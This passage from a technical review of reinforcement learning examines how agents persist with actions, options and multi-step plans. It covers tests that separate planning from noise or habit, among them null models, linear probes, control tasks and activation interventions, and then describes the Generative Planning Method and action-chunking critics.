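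After training, the agents still repeated the previous action on 89% of steps when driving a car up a mountain, 39% when walking over rough ground and 49% when picking up and placing an object, even though the ideal policy for continuous control would adjust its action at every step. Yu and colleagues offer two explanations. The old and new actions often have nearly the same estimated value, as when the arm is lifting the object. The actor network also has limited capacity, which may be better used on moments that need precision, such as the grasp. In either case the agent persists because the old action is still good enough, and it checks this again at each step.

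Action chunks let an agent persist without repeating the same action, since the actions in a chunk can differ. In *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025), a robot arm that used them paused less often early in training and reached a wider range of positions. *SEAR* (2026) adds that learning from whole chunks propagates reward information faster, but executing them open-loop means the agent consults its policy less often.

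### Options and how they collapse

An option is a more flexible unit of behaviour. It has its own policy, a set of states where the agent may start it, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. One option might take a robot to the nearest doorway, whatever movements that requires. A higher-level policy chooses an option, lets it run until it stops, and then chooses again. The option-critic method learns the options' policies and stopping rules from reward.

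Let Q(s, o) be the expected return from continuing option o in state s, and V(s) the expected return from choosing afresh. The advantage of continuing is A = Q(s, o) − V(s). Training makes stopping less likely where A is positive and more likely where it is negative. But if the higher-level policy always chooses the best option, V(s) equals the largest of the option values, so A is zero when the current option is the best one and negative otherwise. Training can then only make stopping more likely, and the options shrink towards single steps. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) traces this tendency to the theory, in which single actions are enough to solve any Markov decision process optimally.

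Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, tested whether the learned stopping rules contribute anything. In Four Rooms, a small grid world with doorways between the rooms, agents with more options reach the goal faster. In one version of the task, nearly all of this benefit remained when Liu and Jing forced agents to stop their option after every step. Going from one option to eight cut the expected journey from about 960 steps to 123 for these agents, and to 117 for agents that learned when to stop.

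The extra options served as backups. Within a typical option, the policy had settled on a bad action in about 60% of states because it barely explored. With eight options, the chance that all of them were bad in the same state was only 4%. When Liu and Jing restored exploration inside a single option, its expected journey in another version of the task fell from 307 steps to 55. Learned stopping had an inconsistent effect of its own in that version, shortening journeys during training by 12–24% with two options and lengthening them by 11–37% with eight.

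To keep options from shrinking, Harb and colleagues penalize the agent by η, which they call a deliberation cost, whenever an option stops. This replaces A with A + η in the training rule, so stopping becomes more likely only where the current option is worse than a fresh choice by more than η. Such an agent resembles Bratman's theatre-goer, for whom switching isn't worth the trouble.

The fee is hard to set. If it is small compared with the differences in value, the options still get shorter. If it is very large, A + η is positive everywhere, no option learns to stop, and the first one chosen lasts for the whole episode. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, point out that training can also favour a long-running option until it dominates the others.

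Ammoura and colleagues measured both kinds of failure in Four Rooms. Under plain option-critic, options lasted 1.5 steps on average, and the agent took 27 steps to reach the goal. Under a 2025 method whose penalty for switching options shrinks the longer an option has lasted, options lasted 27 steps and the agent took 69 to reach the goal. Their own method sets the penalty to the gap in value between the current option and the next best, or to zero if another option is better. Under this method, options lasted 3 steps and the agent reached the goal in 19. They also tested it in a pinball game where the goal moved halfway through training. In the first ten episodes after the move, their agent succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 18% for a fixed penalty and 15% for the duration-based one, though results varied widely between training runs.

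The agent could not have learned this fee from reward. A fee can only reduce the return, so training the agent to maximise the return drives the fee to zero, and Ammoura and colleagues had to train the fee towards a separate target. Their fee also disappears as soon as another option looks even slightly better, so it gives the agent little of the theatre-goer's inertia that a fixed fee provides.

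### Persistence without a goal

Running these methods in a world with no rewards would show which of them need a goal. Correlated noise would drift just as far, and the fixed and random repeats would last just as long. A TempoRL agent would value every duration equally and choose among them at random, which would still produce some long runs. TAAC would repeat its previous action about half the time. An agent with a fixed deliberation cost would be the most persistent, because it could avoid the penalty by staying with its first option.

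Where there are rewards, they can shape the durations in TempoRL, the repeats in TAAC and the behaviour of options. But TempoRL and TAAC never specify anything about the future beyond repeating the same action. An option can in principle lead to a particular place, such as a doorway, but Ammoura and colleagues say their results don't show that the learned options had specialised in this way.

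## How can a plan be told from noise or habit?

An agent may hold the same course for twenty steps because its noise drifts slowly or because its program repeats actions, and an observer could mistake either for a plan. A well-learned habit can look even more like a plan. Six tests help distinguish these possibilities, but none rules out every alternative.

### Persistence compared with noise

Whether a run of similar actions is surprisingly long depends on what a process without plans would produce. Such a process, fitted to simple statistics of the behaviour, is a null model. Take a robot whose sideways speed varies around zero, with a correlation of ρ between one step and the next. If the speeds are only first-order autoregressive noise with a normal distribution, the chance that the robot changes direction at any step is

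arccos(ρ)/π

With independent noise, the chance of changing direction at each step is 1/2, so the average run in one direction lasts two steps. When the correlation between consecutive noise values is ρ = 0.95, that chance is about 0.10 and the average run lasts about ten steps, so a robot that moves left for ten steps may just be drifting.

For this test, researchers measure the autocorrelation of the agent's actions (how closely each resembles earlier ones) and fit a noise process to match it. They then simulate thousands of recordings from that process and count how many contain runs as long as the real ones. The full distribution of run lengths is more informative than the average. A process that changes direction with probability 0.1 at every step has runs that average 10 steps with a standard deviation of 9.5, while an agent that keeps crossing a ten-square room has runs that are all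 close to 10.

A null model's output has to match the behaviour as measured. In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, simulated brain cells needed an underlying firing rate with a coefficient of 0.8 to reproduce the average autocorrelation of real spike counts, which was about 0.19, because random spiking hides much of the persistence. A robot's body can add persistence instead, since a heavy car moves smoothly even if its controller is erratic. The null model's noise should therefore pass through the same motors and physics as the agent's actions.

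Beating the null model rules out only the kind of noise that model describes. The agent in the ten-square room might beat it just by turning round whenever it touches a wall. An agent that fails to beat it may still be planning, because in a changeable world it may have good reasons to change direction at irregular intervals.

### Announced and executed actions

If an agent outputs several future actions, researchers can check whether it later takes them. They should compare these outputs with a constant-velocity baseline, which predicts that the agent will keep moving at its current velocity. For example, a robot travelling at 1 metre per step might output its speeds for the next four steps, execute only the first, and then output new speeds based on a new observation.

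| Steps ahead | Announced | Executed | Baseline | Error of announcement | Error of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The first two steps provide no evidence of a plan, because the baseline does equally well. By the fourth, the announcement's error is 89% lower than the baseline's. If the robot had announced and kept a steady speed of 1.0, both the announcement and the baseline would have been perfectly accurate. Averages over a long drive can hide this, since most driving is steady, so it helps to report turns and stops separately.

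Agreement between a planned sequence and the agent's actions is uninformative if the program executes the whole sequence open-loop, because the agent has no chance to deviate. Disagreement doesn't rule out a plan either, since a model-predictive controller may revise its plan at every step. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also point out that MuZero need not carry out the sequence its search favours.

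Even an accurate prediction of an agent's action may not be a plan. For example, if a robot brakes by reflex whenever a wall is less than two metres away, a network could learn to predict the braking without influencing it.

### The timing of changes

An agent that holds a plan for reasons should change it when those reasons change. Suppose an agent normally changes its announced route on 5% of steps. If those changes were random, about 14% of three-step periods would contain at least one (1 − 0.95³). If 60% of the three-step periods after an obstacle appears on the route contain a change, random switching is a poor explanation.

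An agent that changes its route when an obstacle suddenly appears might be swerving by reflex, whatever it had planned. Researchers can check this by placing an equally conspicuous obstacle just off the route. An agent acting on reflex would react to both obstacles, while one with a plan should mostly ignore the one that isn't in its way. Changing route long before reaching the obstacle, when there is nothing yet to swerve around, also suggests that the agent isn't acting on reflex.

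A recurrent network can keep computing while its surroundings stay the same, so a change without new information is not necessarily noise. The network may have found a flaw in its plan or a better route. A well-timed change can also come from habit. A commuter who always turns at the church is responding to information, but may not be thinking about where the turn leads.

### Reading the future from hidden activations

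When an agent doesn't report what it will do, researchers look for information about its future behaviour in its hidden state. They record activations over many episodes and train a linear probe, which computes weighted sums of those activations, to predict something like the agent's next turn. They then test the probe on new episodes.

A successful prediction is weak evidence of a plan. Anyone who knows a light-seeking robot's position, heading and rule, for example, can work out its entire path to the lamp. If the activations describe the robot's present situation, a probe may be able to predict the path too, although the robot has settled nothing in advance. In a fully predictable world, the next state is s′ = f(s, a). If the policy is a fixed rule a = π(s), then

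s′ = f(s, π(s))

Applying this formula repeatedly gives every later state and action, so the future can be worked out from the present whether or not the agent ever considers it.

Three comparisons help distinguish a plan from noise or habit. Researchers can give a second probe only the current observation, to see how much of the future is easy to read from the input. They can give another probe only recent behaviour, which reveals momentum and steady preferences, such as a tendency to turn left. They can also train the probe on an untrained network with the same structure. Even with random weights, a recurrent network mixes its inputs and retains traces of earlier ones, so a probe may succeed without the agent having learned anything.

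The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, used a simulated fly's hidden state to predict its left and right turns 8 to 15 seconds ahead with 82% accuracy. Predictions from an untrained network were 54% accurate, those from recent movement 75%, and those from the raw body sensors 79%. The hidden state's advantage is therefore 28 percentage points over the untrained network but only three over the sensors.

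Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, used a weaker baseline. They decoded a foraging agent's position 50–100 steps ahead and compared the errors with the agent's average displacement over the same time. This comparison does not rule out that the decoder was only extrapolating from the agent's current position and heading. They had also trained the network to output the agent's current position, and without that training the decoding was no better than chance.

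The observation baseline can also mislead, because a linear probe may be too simple to extract information that is present in the raw pixels. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a powerful enough probe can recover any property that is computable from the input. So when a linear probe does better on the hidden state than on the pixels, the network may only have made information about the future easier to extract, without having any more of it than the pixels contain.

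### Control tasks and slow signals

A probe may also learn the task itself instead of finding an answer the network has already computed. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed measuring this by training the same kind of probe on meaningless labels. The probes in the study identified parts of speech using ELMo, a language model. For the control task, every word got a random label from the same 45 categories used for parts of speech. If "dog" got category 17, it kept that category in every sentence, so the probe could succeed only by memorising words.

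A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task. A more complex probe, a small neural network, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network's low selectivity means it could have matched the linear probe on real parts of speech largely by memorising.

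*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that a network encodes the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the underlying assumption that performance on the control task depends only on the probe. In its experiments, control scores fell sharply when the probes were applied to a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one. If a network makes individual words easy to recognise, a probe can more easily memorise the random labels assigned to them.

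For behaviour over time, the random control labels should keep their natural order. *Refit the Probe* (2026) does this by swapping whole sequences of labels between episodes. On a task where a network had to track whether a count was odd or even, the real probes scored at least 99.97% and the control probes about 50%.

Keeping the order matters because slowly changing signals can correlate by chance. Suppose an activation and an aspect of behaviour are unrelated, but each has a correlation of 0.95 with its own value one step earlier. Over 1,000 steps, their chance correlations are as large as those between independent signals over about 51 steps. The usual 5% significance threshold for a correlation therefore rises from 0.06 to about 0.27.

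Neuroscientists often face this problem because their recordings drift. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* describes the resulting "nonsense correlations" between unrelated signals, and *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* warns that testing a decoder on held-out data does not prevent them. The second paper uses 1,000 artificial sessions with the same statistics as the real one to measure how well a decoder can perform by chance. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* instead compares each recording with behaviour from other days. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* explains that this comparison does not require successive trials to be independent.

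Both methods are easy to apply to artificial agents, which can run for thousands of episodes, but they don't rule out every alternative to planning. If an agent is biased toward left turns for a whole episode, its activations in that episode will predict its turns there better than its turns in other episodes, even if it never plans a turn.

A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the network may encode the property in a layer the researchers did not probe or in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

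### Predicting planners and non-planners

Chung and colleagues compared four agents that played Sokoban. MuZero and Thinker are explicit planners, DRC is planner-like, and IMPALA, an actor-critic agent, served as the non-planning case. They used a separate network to predict each agent's next five actions and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right.

The predictor first received only the board and the agent's current action, and then also what Chung and colleagues call the agent's inner state. For MuZero, this was the sequence of moves its search had visited most; for Thinker, all the sequences it had simulated; and for the DRC and IMPALA, hidden activations.

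Chung and colleagues raised the predictor's accuracy from 40% to 87% by giving it MuZero's plan. If errors on the five actions were independent, accuracy per action would have risen from 83% to 97%. The gains for the DRC and IMPALA were only moderate. In their conference slides, they describe IMPALA's gain as minimal and interpret the gains as following how much each type of agent plans.

That pattern is clearer for MuZero than for the DRC. MuZero's plan was already a list of moves, whereas the predictor had to learn to interpret the DRC's activations. A small gain could mean that the DRC had hardly any plan or that its plan was hard to interpret. IMPALA's gain, however small, may arise because its activations contain features of the board, such as which boxes are stuck, that would help anyone predict its moves.

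Chung and colleagues also tried to predict the agents' behaviour without looking inside them. They trained a model of Sokoban, ran the agent in it, and gave the predictor the simulated moves. For the DRC and IMPALA, this worked better than reading the explicit planners' plans. IMPALA's behaviour was thus highly predictable, although they classify it as a non-planning agent. The method depended on an accurate model, and reading the inner state was generally more robust when the model was poor or the game was partly random.

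In another experiment, the predictor was used to forecast whether the agent would step on a blue tile within five moves. Access to the agent's inner states improved the forecasts for the explicit planners but not for the DRC or IMPALA. The slides suggest that these two agents probably ignored the tile because it had no bearing on their task. A probe can therefore fail because it tests for something irrelevant to the agent's task.

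### Moving the goal and blocking the route

Psychologists have long used changes in the value of an outcome to separate planning from habit. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the classic experiment. An animal learns to press two levers for two flavours of food. The experimenters then pair one flavour with illness, away from the levers. When the animal returns, neither lever delivers any food. An animal that presses because it expects a particular flavour should immediately avoid the lever for the flavour paired with illness, while one that has only stored how rewarding each lever was should treat both alike. Animals often pass this test early in training but can fail it after a lot of practice.

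Researchers can freeze a trained agent's weights, so that it learns nothing new, and then move the goal or block the usual route. An agent following a fixed routine would still go to the old place. Bush and colleagues, for example, tested their Sokoban agent on levels where walls appeared and disappeared during play.

An agent can adapt to a moved goal or a blocked route without a plan. A light-seeking robot, for example, follows a lamp wherever it is moved, though it has more trouble with a blocked route if the only way round leads away from the light for a while. An agent may also have met many goal positions and blocked routes in training and learned a good response to each. An agent with a plan could still fail if the altered world is unfamiliar and its network represents it incorrectly.

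### Habits that imitate planning

The two-step task was designed to detect planning from choices alone. In the original version, a person first chooses between actions A and B. Action A usually leads to state *a* and B to state *b*, but on 30% of trials each leads to the other state. The person then makes a second choice, which may bring a reward. The reward probabilities drift over time, so the person has to keep learning.

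The informative trials are those where a rare transition ends in a reward. Suppose someone chooses A, lands in *b* and wins. A simple model-free learner credits A and becomes more likely to choose it again. A planner learns that *b* is now the better place to be and, because B usually leads there, becomes more likely to switch to B. Researchers look for this difference by measuring how often people repeat their first choice after each combination of transition and outcome.

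The original task gives little incentive to plan. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, the best planner won on 55.7% of trials and the best simple model-free learner on 55.8%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found that planning did not improve performance. Akam and colleagues therefore studied a simpler version in which good and bad choices differed more. Common transitions occurred 80% of the time, and there was no second choice. One state paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials. In this version, the planner won on 64.9% of trials and the simple learner on 59.4%.

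But in the new version, the simple learner also appeared to plan. It preferred the correct action more strongly on some trials than on others, and choosing correctly made a rewarded common transition more likely. After such a transition, it tended to repeat its choice partly because it had already preferred that action. Akam and colleagues could remove this false sign of planning by accounting for whether the previous choice had been correct.

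Two other strategies are harder to unmask. The first, "reward-as-cue", treats the last outcome as a signal for what to do next:

- after a reward in *a* or no reward in *b*, choose A;
- after a reward in *b* or no reward in *a*, choose B.

An agent that follows this rule will switch to B after choosing A, landing in *b* and winning, as the planner would. Yet following the rule requires no prediction of where an action leads, and an agent can learn it from reward alone. When *a* is the better state, the rule selects A on 80% of trials. A then wins 68% of the time and B wins 32%, so the strategy wins on about 61% of trials (0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32), or slightly less because of the swaps, which is still better than the simple learner.

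The second strategy, "latent-state", keeps a running estimate of which state is currently better. If *a* and *b* are equally likely to be better at first, one reward in *a* raises the probability that *a* is better to 80%, and a second raises it to about 94%, ignoring the small chance of a swap in between. The agent chooses A when its estimate favors *a* and B when it favors *b*. This strategy earned about as much as planning, and its choices looked much the same.

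Akam and colleagues could still tell the strategies apart in simulated data. Choices under reward-as-cue depend only on the previous trial, whereas choices under planning and latent-state also depend on earlier trials. To distinguish planning from latent-state, they fitted models of both to ten sessions of 10,000 trials each, and the correct model fitted better every time. They expect this to be harder with real subjects, who provide less data and may mix strategies.

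Another remedy is to change which action usually leads to which state. A reward in state *a* then no longer has a fixed connection with choosing action A, but a planner that tracks the transitions can adjust. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* introduced such reversals. They make a habit much harder to learn, but a recurrent network trained for millions of steps might have enough memory and practice to learn one.

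Whether a latent-state agent counts as a planner is debatable. Akam and colleagues call the agent's estimate of the latent state a form of world model and suggest that model-free and model-based learning lie on a spectrum. But the agent doesn't meet the definition of decision-time planning, because it doesn't consider the consequences of its possible actions.

### Changing the activations

A network might contain an accurate forecast of the agent's behaviour that has no influence on what the agent does. Researchers test for this influence by altering the activations. Suppose a probe predicts from a robot's hidden state that the robot will turn left at the next junction. Researchers can add a vector to the activations so that the probe predicts a right turn instead. If the robot uses this information, it should turn right at the junction, and perhaps move to the right side of the corridor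 beforehand.

The result is weaker evidence of a plan if the robot turns right immediately, because the vector may have acted directly on the next motor command. Large changes can also disrupt a network in ways that happen to produce the expected behaviour, so a control with random vectors of similar size is useful. When Bush and colleagues tried to steer their Sokoban agent onto a longer route by changing its third layer, they succeeded in 98.8% of levels with the probe's vectors and 27.8% with random ones.

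An intervention might also change what the robot perceives. If the vector makes the network respond as if a wall blocked the left branch, even a purely reactive robot will turn right. Researchers can test for this by checking whether the outputs of wall probes also change. They can also stop the intervention before the robot reaches the junction. If the robot still turns right, its hidden state has carried the change forward.

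A negative result is hard to interpret. *Refit the Probe* argues that removing a single direction from the activations does not test whether the network needs the information, because the information may remain elsewhere, where a newly trained probe could find it.

Even a successful intervention may reveal a habit rather than a plan. A network could have learned several fixed routines and use part of its hidden state to select one. Changing that part would alter many later actions, even though the network never compared the routines or predicted their outcomes.

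| Test | Alternative excluded | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent persists in ways that fitted noise does not | Drift or random repetition of the kind modelled | The surroundings or a reflex may produce the pattern |
| It does what it announced, more closely than constant velocity predicts | Simply carrying on as before | The announcement may only forecast a reflex |
| It changes course after relevant news | Random switching | A reflex or habit may respond to the same cue |
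| Its hidden state predicts its behaviour better than observations, recent behaviour or an untrained network do | Easily read inputs, steady tendencies and effects of the network's structure | The network may describe the present well without settling the future |
| It adapts at once to a moved goal or blocked route | A fixed routine | A flexible reflex or a latent-state habit may also adapt |
| Changing its activations alters later actions as predicted | A forecast with no effect on behaviour | The change may affect perception or select a stored routine |

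## How can a policy learn multi-step plans from reward alone?

An agent that outputs its next several actions makes some of these tests easier, because researchers can read the plan directly. Zhang and colleagues built such an agent with their Generative Planning Method (GPM). They wanted it to explore as persistently as an agent that repeats actions, but with more varied sequences and without the model and heavy computation that planning usually needs. The agent trains without plan labels. A critic learns to estimate the return from a sequence of actions, and the policy learns to output sequences with high estimates.

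### One random choice, many actions

GPM's policy is a plan generator, a recurrent network that takes the current state s and outputs L actions. It picks the first one much as soft actor-critic does, by adding noise to an average:

a₁ = μ(s) + σ(s)·n

The network computes the average μ and the spread σ, and n is a random number for each dimension of the action. Each later action follows from the one before:

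aᵢ₊₁ = aᵢ + g(hᵢ₊₁, aᵢ)

Here h is the recurrent network's hidden state, which starts from s and takes in each action in turn, and g is a learned adjustment. If L is 1, only the first formula remains and the generator is an ordinary actor.

Noise enters only at the first action, so s and a₁ determine the rest of the plan. In the driving task, an action is a target position with two coordinates, so two random numbers determine a path of 20 positions. Independent noise at every step would take 40 random numbers, and many of the deviations would cancel out. With GPM, a first position slightly to the left can lead to a whole left turn, if the generator has learned to continue it that way.

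The drawback is that the same first action from a given state always leads to the same plan. A car can't try both "straight on, then left" and "straight on, then right" if the two begin with the same movement. It has to find the other turn later, when it generates a new plan further along the road.

### What a plan is worth

A plan's value is the expected return from executing its actions in order and then following the policy. GPM's critic estimates this value for every prefix of a plan. For a three-action plan, it outputs Q(s, a₁), Q(s, a₁, a₂) and Q(s, a₁, a₂, a₃). It computes each value after the first by adding a learned increment to the previous one.

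The increment from Q(s, a₁) to Q(s, a₁, a₂) is the effect of choosing the second action now instead of after seeing the next state. With exact values and an optimal policy, this effect is never positive.

To train the critic, the program picks a state from the replay buffer together with the l actions that followed it, where l is a random length from 1 to L. It then moves Q(s, a₁, …, aₗ) towards the target

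y = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γˡ⁻¹rₗ + γˡQ′(sₗ, τ′)

where sₗ is the state after those actions, τ′ is a new plan that the generator produces there, and Q′ is a slowly updated copy of the critic. Suppose l = 3, the rewards were 1, 0 and 2, γ = 0.9, and Q′ values the new plan at 10. The target is 1 + 0 + 1.62 + 7.29 = 9.91. News of the third reward reaches the starting state in a single update, as it does in TempoRL. As in soft actor-critic, the target also includes a bonus for randomness, but only for the first action of a plan.

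The generator learns from the critic. Its training objective is to make Q(s, a₁, …, aₗ) as large as possible, averaged over stored states and random lengths. By the chain rule, the gradient for its weights θ is the average of

(∂Q/∂plan) × (∂plan/∂θ)

The first factor gives the effect of each action on the predicted return. If it is 0.5 for the third steering action, steering 0.1 further at that step should add about 0.05 to the return. The second factor gives the effect of each weight on the plan. Together they show how to change the weights so that the generator steers a little further next time. The critic, which learned from rewards, provides the correction that a label would provide in supervised learning.

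Because the prefix lengths are random, the start of a plan gets more training than the end. The first action is in every sampled prefix, but the tenth action of a 20-step plan is in only 55% of them and the last is in 5%.

The critic also complicates the label "model-free". To value a sequence of actions, it has to account to some extent for where they lead, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as having its own "latent dynamics model". But it outputs only values and was never trained to predict the next state or reward, so it isn't the explicit model that the strict definition of planning requires.

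### Keeping a plan or replacing it

At each step, a GPM agent goes through the following cycle:

1. It removes the action it has just taken from its old plan.
2. It generates a new plan from the current state.
3. If the old plan has run out, it adopts the new one. Otherwise it compares the two and decides whether to switch.
4. It executes the first action of the chosen plan and stores the transition in the buffer.

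Between these steps, the program updates the critic, the generator and the threshold for switching.

The comparison covers only as many actions as the old plan has left. If three remain, the critic values them against the first three of the new plan, so a new plan gets no credit for anything it contains after that. Let D be the new plan's advantage in value and e the threshold. The chance of switching is

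1 / (1 + exp(e − D))

At e = 2, an agent whose two plans are equally good switches with probability 0.12. The probability rises to 0.73 if the new plan is better by 3 and falls to 0.05 if it is worse by 1.

After training, the agent switches only if D is greater than e, so it would never switch for an improvement of 1.9 but always would for one of 2.1. This is the inertia of Bratman's theatre-goer. The threshold works much like the deliberation cost of Harb and colleagues, except that it doesn't reduce the reward. The agent also does a minimal kind of decision-time planning, since it chooses its current action by comparing the predicted returns of two sequences.

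The program adjusts the threshold e by a rule instead of learning it from reward. It raises e if the agent has been keeping its plans for fewer steps than a target on average, and lowers e, though never below zero, if the agent has been keeping them for more. Zhang and colleagues set the target to half the plan length. If old and new plans always had equal value, 20-step plans would need an e of about 2.4 to reach the target of ten steps.

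Most of GPM's benchmark tasks used three-step plans, with a target of keeping each plan for 1.5 steps on average. If the old and new plans had equal values, an agent with a switching threshold (e) of zero would switch half the time and still keep each plan for 1.75 steps on average. Because this exceeds the target, the threshold would stay at zero, and the agent would have no built-in preference for its old plan. "Commitment" therefore describes GPM much better in driving than in these tasks.

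### What the designers supplied

| Aspect of the plan | Built in | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The network always outputs L actions | Nothing |
| Shape | A repeated action or straight path to start from, and a smoothing penalty in driving | How plans depart from the starting shape |
| Value | A separate value for each prefix | The values |
| Commitment | A threshold for switching, adjusted towards half the plan length | How much better or worse a new plan is |

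The starting shape comes from the formula for later actions. If g starts out close to zero, the generator simply repeats a₁, so an untrained GPM agent explores by action repeat. For driving, Zhang and colleagues changed the formula to

aᵢ₊₁ = aᵢ + (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) + g

which continues in the same direction at the same speed. An untrained driving plan is thus roughly the constant-velocity baseline, and only its later bends and changes of speed can count as learned. Even the smoothness of the bends is partly designed. The penalty applies to the path's largest third derivative, which is high when acceleration changes abruptly.

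In driving, the network gives planned positions relative to the car, so an old plan becomes outdated when the car moves. At each step, the program converts the old plan to fixed map coordinates, then back to coordinates relative to the car's new position, so that it still refers to the same places on the road.

GPM's program builds in some of the features on the working list. It makes plans extend over time and cause the agent's actions, and it also makes the agent keep a plan by default, where that happens. Reward has to supply the direction towards an outcome and the values that make a revision reasonable. Learning these without plan labels is a substantial achievement, but a narrower one than learning to plan from nothing.

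### When stored sequences mislead

Zhang and colleagues cut their training sequences from the stored actions at arbitrary points, so a sequence may not match any plan the agent had. This lets them use all of the agent's experience, but it also exposes GPM to the bias in the two-door example, where "forward, then left" appeared to be worth 1 instead of 0.5 because the agent that filled the buffer had looked first.

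In that example, the true increment for fixing "left" early is −0.5, but GPM's critic would learn an increment of zero because its training data are biased. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss this problem, but it follows from their training rule.

*Decoupled Q-Chunking* supplies the general theory. It compares the stored experience with what would have happened if the agent had repeated the same action sequences without looking. The difference is measured by d, the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two cases. For the two doors, d is 1/2, because the agent's choice always matches the unlocked door in the data but would match it only half the time under blind repetition.

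If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and sequences have h steps, the error in the estimated value of copying the stored sequences blindly is at most

γd / [(1 − γ)(1 − (1 − d)γʰ)]

With γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100. For ten-step sequences, a gap of d = 0.01 allows an error of about 9.5, and d = 0.05 allows about 35. In the paper's worst case, which resembles the two doors, chance puts the agent in one of two states where different actions earn reward. In a fully predictable world, d is zero and this bias disappears.

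Choosing the best sequence instead of copying a typical one can increase the loss. However small the average gap, the loss can approach half the highest possible value, because the critic can score a lucky success as highly as a reliable one. Suppose the hall has only a hatch, which is open one time in 20, and the agent that filled the buffer went through only when it saw that the hatch was open. "Forward, then through the hatch" always earned 1 in the data, but an agent that commits to this sequence in advance will earn 0.05 on average. To guarantee a good result, the gap has to be small for every stored sequence, not just on average.

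The following estimates of how much GPM's replanning would limit the harm are derived from its equations and are not published results. They ignore discounting and assume that the critic values single actions correctly.

Suppose the agent enters the hall planning to go left and sees that the right-hand door is the unlocked one. The rest of its old plan is worth 0 and a new plan is worth 1, so D = 1. At e = 2, it switches with probability 0.27. It earns 1 when its original guess was right and an average of 0.27 when it was wrong, or about 0.63 overall. After training, it switches only if D exceeds e, so it keeps to its plan and earns 0.5 on average. If the reward were 10 instead of 1, it would almost always switch. At a given threshold, replanning therefore prevents large losses more reliably than small ones.

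The agent's own experience is also less misleading than that of an agent that always looks first. If the agent filled the buffer itself, "forward, then left" would earn an average of 0.63 in the data, the same as the agent earns. That is still more than the 0.5 the sequence earns when it is fixed in advance, because the data also include the times when the agent switched to the correct door.

Replanning doesn't help an agent that finds the hatch closed, because it has nothing better to switch to. Training on every prefix helps a little. With two-step plans, the critic values "forward" alone at 0.05 and the whole sequence at 1, an average of 0.525, so the generator would still prefer this plan to a reliable alternative worth 0.4. An agent that learns online will eventually find the hatch closed, and these failures will enter the buffer and lower the estimate, but an agent that learns only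 from a fixed dataset never gets that correction.

### From Q-chunking to shorter commitments

Since 2025, researchers have developed similar methods under the name action chunking. Roboticists had popularised the technique for imitation learning, where a network copies short sequences of actions from demonstrations. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* introduced Q-chunking, in which both the policy and the critic work with chunks of h actions. The critic's target is like GPM's with l fixed at h, and the agent executes each chunk in full before using a new observation.

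The paper describes this target as unbiased, unlike an older shortcut, the n-step return, which adds up several stored rewards but credits them all to the first action. If the agent has improved since those rewards were stored, they understate the first action's value, because the actions that followed it were worse than those the agent would choose now. A chunked critic avoids this error by taking all the actions as input.

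That removes one bias but not the one in the two-door case. *Decoupled Q-Chunking*, which shares two authors with the earlier paper, adds the missing condition that the actions in a chunk must not depend on the states the agent passed through while executing it. Later work still often omits this condition. For example, *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the n-step bias is eliminated because the critic and the stored rewards refer to the same actions.

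Q-chunking also relies on examples of behaviour. Before the agent practises, it learns from a fixed dataset, which may come from human operators or scripted programs. One network learns to imitate the chunks in the data, and the policy has to stay close to them while seeking higher value. These chunks need not be correct plans, so they aren't quite plan labels, but the agent can learn from them what coherent behaviour looks like. An agent that used chunks with an ordinary Gaussian policy, without having to stay close to the data, performed poorly.

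*Decoupled Q-Chunking* keeps the long chunks in the critic but uses shorter ones in the policy. The critic might evaluate 25 actions at once, while the policy outputs only the next five, or even one. A second critic learns to estimate how good a short chunk would be if the agent continued it in the best way. The agent then samples 32 short chunks from a network that imitates the dataset and executes the one with the highest estimate.

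This approach reduces the harm from the bias but doesn't correct the long critic's values. An agent that observes its surroundings again after one action will take the unlocked door, whatever it had predicted. The paper proves that observing frequently works well under certain conditions, such as when the data contain few lucky shortcuts like the hatch. The second critic doesn't protect against these shortcuts, because it favours the continuation that looks best in the data, and that can be a lucky one.

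In a simulated task with four cubes, this method succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 35% for Q-chunking. Executing just the first part of each Q-chunking sequence raised its success rate to only 40%. In a large maze with a humanoid robot, the best version of the method used a policy that output one action at a time and succeeded 92% of the time, but the older n-step method reached 95%. A critic that evaluates long action sequences can therefore help an agent that never outputs a plan, though it is not always necessary.

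*Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) also combines the two approaches. It keeps an ordinary single-action critic, so the policy can react at every step, and pulls that critic's estimates towards those of a chunked critic, which accumulate less error.

### How much of a chunk to execute

The best number of actions to commit to at once varies from one moment to the next. A robot can safely follow a long sequence of actions, or chunk, on a straight path but may need to look again near a turn. In *ACSAC*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the critic to choose the length. The agent draws several candidate chunks from a network that imitates a dataset, uses the critic to estimate the value of every prefix of each chunk, and executes the prefix with the highest value.

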